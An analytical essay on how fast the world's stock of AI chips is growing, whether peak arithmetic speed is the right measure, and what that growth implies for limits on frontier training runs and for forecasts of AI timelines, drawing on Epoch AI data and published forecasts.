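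Starting in 2024 leaves out the H100 boom and lowers the growth rate of NVIDIA's additions to 2.7x. The remaining difference from 2.5x comes from some combination of other chipmakers, later quarters and revisions to the data.

The change from seven months to nine is a real slowdown in additions, mostly because the roughly sixfold growth of 2023 ended. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

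### Chips from other makers

The later data rule out Epoch's early suggestion that TPUs might match NVIDIA's total, at least for recent chips. According to the January 2026 figures, by the end of 2024 Google had acquired TPUs equivalent to about 0.94 million H100s since late 2022, while NVIDIA had sold the equivalent of about 4.7 million since early 2022. The count omits older TPUs, but it would take an implausibly large number of them to make up the difference.

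In that release, NVIDIA had over 60% of the computing power in the dataset, compared with over 66% in Epoch AI's more recent figures. Much of the difference probably comes from a March 2026 revision, in which Epoch AI used new disclosures from Amazon to cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The Trainium estimates are the weakest part of the dataset, and errors in them also change NVIDIA's calculated share.

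NVIDIA's lead may not last. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which handles TPU production for Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was twice as much as in the previous quarter and about 2.5 times the dataset's figure for the same quarter of 2025. If other makers keep expanding this fast, a count of NVIDIA's chips alone will miss more of the world's growth in AI compute.

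### Is peak speed the right measure?

All these figures measure peak arithmetic speed, and a chip can become more useful without getting faster at arithmetic. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but Epoch's dataset puts both in one category and counts each as one H100-equivalent.

Inference, which means running a finished model, depends heavily on memory. To produce each piece of text, the chips have to read the model's parameters and a record of the text so far from memory. That record gets long when an AI agent works through a long task, and the chips can then spend much of their time waiting for data. Large models also need fast links between chips.

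*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that compares chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combines that index with the sales data. It finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6x, doubling about every five and a half months, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x, doubling almost every nine months.

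This is a serious objection to using the ten-month figure to estimate how many agents the world's chips can run, because the figure would make growth look far too slow. But the evidence covers only one year and one kind of work, and it does not include a corrected rate for 2019 to 2024. Peak speed is still a more natural measure for training, where developers process large batches of data at once and keep the arithmetic circuits busier.

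## How to use the growth rate in arguments about training runs and timelines

When Epoch announced its estimate, it argued that chip supply could eventually limit training runs. The argument has three premises:

1. The largest training run uses 4 to 5 times as many FLOP each year.
2. The installed stock of chips grows about 2.3x a year.
3. A training run cannot use more FLOP than the existing chips can perform while it lasts.

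If both growth rates continue, the largest run will take up a growing share of the stock until it needs every chip. After that, runs can grow only as fast as the stock. This would happen eventually with any gap between the two rates, so the argument matters in practice only if the date when it happens is near.

### The argument in numbers

At the end of 2024 the stock had a peak speed of 3.9e21 FLOP/s. In 90 days at 40% of that peak, it could perform

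3.9e21 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2e28 FLOP

The 5e26 FLOP that went into Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, is 4% of that. The stock could therefore have done about 24 such runs at once. If runs grow by a factor r each year and the stock by a factor g, one run needs the whole stock after

years = ln 24 / ln(r/g)

| Growth of runs | Growth of the stock | Years until one run needs the whole stock |
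|---|---|---|
| 4.5x | 2.3x | 4.7 |
| 5x | 2.6x | 4.9 |
| 5x | 3.3x | 7.7 |

Counting from the end of 2024, the first two cases reach the limit in late 2029 and the third in 2032. The third case is generous because 3.3x is the growth rate of quarterly additions, and the stock estimated from sales data grew more slowly, at 2.6x a year.

The 90 days and the 40% are illustrative, and so is treating Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as a run of late 2024. Errors in these assumptions matter little, because even if the stock could do twice as much work as assumed, the first date would move by only one year. The growth rates matter more. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows frontier training compute growing 5x a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If the stock grows 2.6x a year, the limit is 7.4 years away at the 4x rate and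 3.8 years away at the 6x rate.

Developers now publish so little that it is hard to tell whether training runs have followed this trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) puts the pretraining of a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3e27 FLOP. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) *My picture of the present in AI* arrives at the same number by assuming that a company ran 300 megawatts of chips for three months.

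The rebuilt stock of late 2025 could do 3.5e28 FLOP in 90 days, so the 1.3e27 FLOP used for pretraining is a little under 4% of it. The share predicted for that date in the first row of the table is 8%. If later training stages used as much compute as pretraining, however, the true share would be about 7.5%, very close to the prediction. This evidence is too weak to show whether the gap is closing.

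Nesov's forecast includes a slowdown. Pretraining compute grows 3.9x a year until it reaches 2e28 FLOP in 2028, then 2.2x a year until it reaches 2.2e29 FLOP in 2031.

### Longer runs, lower precision and other chips

Developers can postpone the limit by training for longer. A nine-month run performs three times as much computation as a 90-day run on the same chips. Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, and estimates that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029).

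Longer training runs have also contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If that means a third on a logarithmic scale, other factors account for 2.9x a year of a 5x annual trend, which is not much above the 2.6x annual growth in the installed stock. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to maintain the 5x trend, or growth in training compute will slow.

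Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gives another factor of about two, but the calculation of 1.3e27 FLOP already assumes 8-bit training. Developers can also use TPUs and other non-NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA's share is about two thirds, so counting these chips makes the stock about 1.5 times as large.

Together, these three changes allow 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 times as much training. That delays the first date in the table by 3.3 years, from 4.7 to 8.0. But they are one-time gains, and once developers have used them, the gap between the growth rates is as wide as before.

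### One developer has only part of the stock

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five leading developers used in December 2025:

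| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The total is about 6.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents are operating worldwide, depending on how long new chips take to install. It concludes that the five probably used less than half of them. The rest goes to smaller developers, cloud customers and uses such as the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

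Even within one company, training runs share compute with other work. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He estimated that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, and likely more. Tying up about half the company's chips for three months would "be pretty irresponsible", he said.

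Suppose a developer has 12% of the world's chips and can spare half of them for one run. That is 6% of the total, which makes the limit arrive 4.2 years earlier and more than cancels the 3.3 years gained above. On these assumptions, the developer runs out of chips in late 2028.

A developer can delay this by taking a larger share of the stock. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Developers can also rent chips from each other, as Anthropic now does with the whole of xAI's first Colossus data center. But a developer's share can only grow so far. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five.

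After that, the leading developers can expand their compute only as fast as chip production grows. The supply limit will therefore probably slow their growth long before any single training run requires every chip.

### Connected chips are scarcer still

The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections, but the installed stock doesn't measure how many chips are connected. The best evidence on that comes from the largest single systems. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, or 2.5x a year. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took two weeks to train, and Epoch AI calculates that Colossus could repeat the run in under two hours.

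More recent growth looks faster. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents to 760,000 by the end of May 2026, and Colossus 2 in Memphis has since reached 1.5 million. The seven-month figure is based on less than two years of data and on whole data centers, so it does not prove that growth in the leading supercomputers sped up.

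Colossus 2, the world's largest data center, could perform 4.7e27 FLOP in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% of peak. A training run that had grown 5x a year since Grok 4 would need 4.3e27 FLOP by November 2026, more than 90% of that. A developer on the 5x trend therefore already needs almost all of Colossus 2, unless it trains for longer, uses lower precision or spreads the run over several sites. Transformer describes training across sites as less efficient.

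Known construction plans would not keep up with the trend. The largest site planned for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which implies growth of only about 2.2x a year from Colossus 2. A larger site is still possible, but data centers of this size take about two years to build, so work on it would already have to be under way.

### How more chips could bring advanced AI sooner

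The chip stock matters in two ways to forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, known as AI timelines. With more chips, developers can train larger models and run more experiments to improve their methods. They can also run more copies of a finished model, and if those copies can do AI research, the effect is like hiring more researchers.

Both routes appear in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its hardware figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He calculated this rate by multiplying 1.65x a year for chip production, which he expected advanced packaging and memory to limit, by 1.35x for chip efficiency. Only the efficiency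 figure is an Epoch trend, yet the resulting rate is almost exactly Epoch's rate for NVIDIA. Dean's forecast from factory capacity is therefore close to Epoch's estimate from past revenue, which mildly supports both.

Dean then estimated the compute for each training run by multiplying the world's stock by the leading company's share, the fraction of its chips used for training, and the length of the run. For the fictional model Agent-1, trained from July 2025 to February 2026, the stock is 18 million H100-equivalents, the company's share is 9% and the training fraction is 40%. That gives about 650,000 H100-equivalents for training, and 4e27 FLOP over the whole run. The leading company's share rises to between 15% and 20% by the end of 2027, so its computing power grows 3.4x a year, much faster than the world's stock.

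For the second route, Dean assumes the company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. The number of copies grows from 300,000 in early 2027 to 600,000 at the end of the year, and each copy becomes almost twice as fast. Their combined output rises 3.7-fold, though the chips assigned to them increase only 2.5-fold. Much of the difference comes from better algorithms, which shrink the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion. Dean calls his production forecast informed but uncertain, and his breakdown of the company's chip use a best guess.

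The production forecast has held up so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. His starting figure for 2024 was too high, but he expected the stock to double in 2025 and it tripled, so the two errors partly cancelled.

Few timeline forecasts are based directly on Epoch's NVIDIA estimate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects global AI computing power to 2031, draws heavily on Dean's work, so it is not an independent check on that work.

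### What a slowdown would do to timelines

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from one developer's computing power instead of the world's stock. They forecast the "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person an hour. The 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

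In their model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power E:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ determines how much additional experiments help, and β determines how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total computing power, C and A then both grow at rates proportional to its growth rate. Since the horizon and computing power have both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that those rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve that of the horizon.

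They tested one part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share algorithms. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the data well, with some levelling off at the top. They do not consider this result decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. That slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% reliability by seven years.

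The ten-month doubling can go into the same model. In the model's data, OpenAI's computing power and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so if growth in OpenAI's computing power slowed to 2.3x a year, the horizon would also double about every ten months instead of every seven. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take 8.3 years instead of 5.8. This is a new calculation, and it applies only once a developer can no longer increase its share of the world's chips.

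### Projecting the stock five years ahead

Small differences between growth rates become large over five years:

| Growth per year | Stock after five years | Years to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | 64 times as large | 5.5 |
| 2.5x | 98 times as large | 5.0 |
| 3.3x | 391 times as large | 3.9 |

(The rates of 2.5x and 3.3x come from quarterly additions, and applying them to the stock is illustrative.)

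The highest projection is six times the lowest, but the dates at which the stock has grown a hundredfold are less than two years apart. The growth rate therefore matters much more to a forecaster who needs the number of chips in a given year than to one who needs a rough date for a milestone.

The highest projection is hard to believe because it would require so much electricity. Multiplying the 2024 stock by 391 gives 1.5 billion H100-equivalents. Dean expects each to need 550 watts of data center power in 2027, so together they would need about 840 gigawatts. That is over 60% of the total generating capacity he projects for the United States. The lowest projection would require about 140 gigawatts. More efficient chips would reduce both figures.

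### Hardware or something else?

The case that hardware matters to AI progress rests partly on the long record of larger training runs producing better models, and partly on the computing power that research requires. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. For example, OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that the total, including experiments, was probably higher, since OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

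GPT-5 and Grok 4 both show that the size of the final training run is a poor guide to a model's ability. According to Transformer, Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A timeline that assumes ability rises with the largest run can be wrong even if its chip forecast is right.

Money may run short before chip factories reach their limits. Since 2023, AI chips have delivered 1.49x as much performance per dollar each year, so spending must grow 2.7x a year for the stock of compute to grow 4x. If annual spending starts at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, as Epoch AI suggests, three years of such growth would bring it to $19 trillion, nearly a fifth of today's gross world product. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five large cloud companies was already on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that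 year. Growth this fast could continue only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

A shortage of training data could also limit how much extra chips improve models. Nesov estimates that the largest model of 2028 would ideally be trained on about 4.5 times as much text as is available, and the largest of 2031 on about 15 times as much. Developers can repeat the same text several times, but he expects models to improve less from 2028 to 2031 than from 2026 to 2028.

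The deepest disagreement is about whether AI researchers could improve algorithms quickly without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume they could not, since computing power is the only input to better algorithms in their main model. If AI labour can replace much of the experimenting, progress could speed up while the stock keeps doubling every ten months, and their proportional rule would fail. Companies can also shift existing chips to this work very quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate cannot last long because no chip supply grows that fast, but over a few months, how a company uses its chips can matter far more than growth in the stock.
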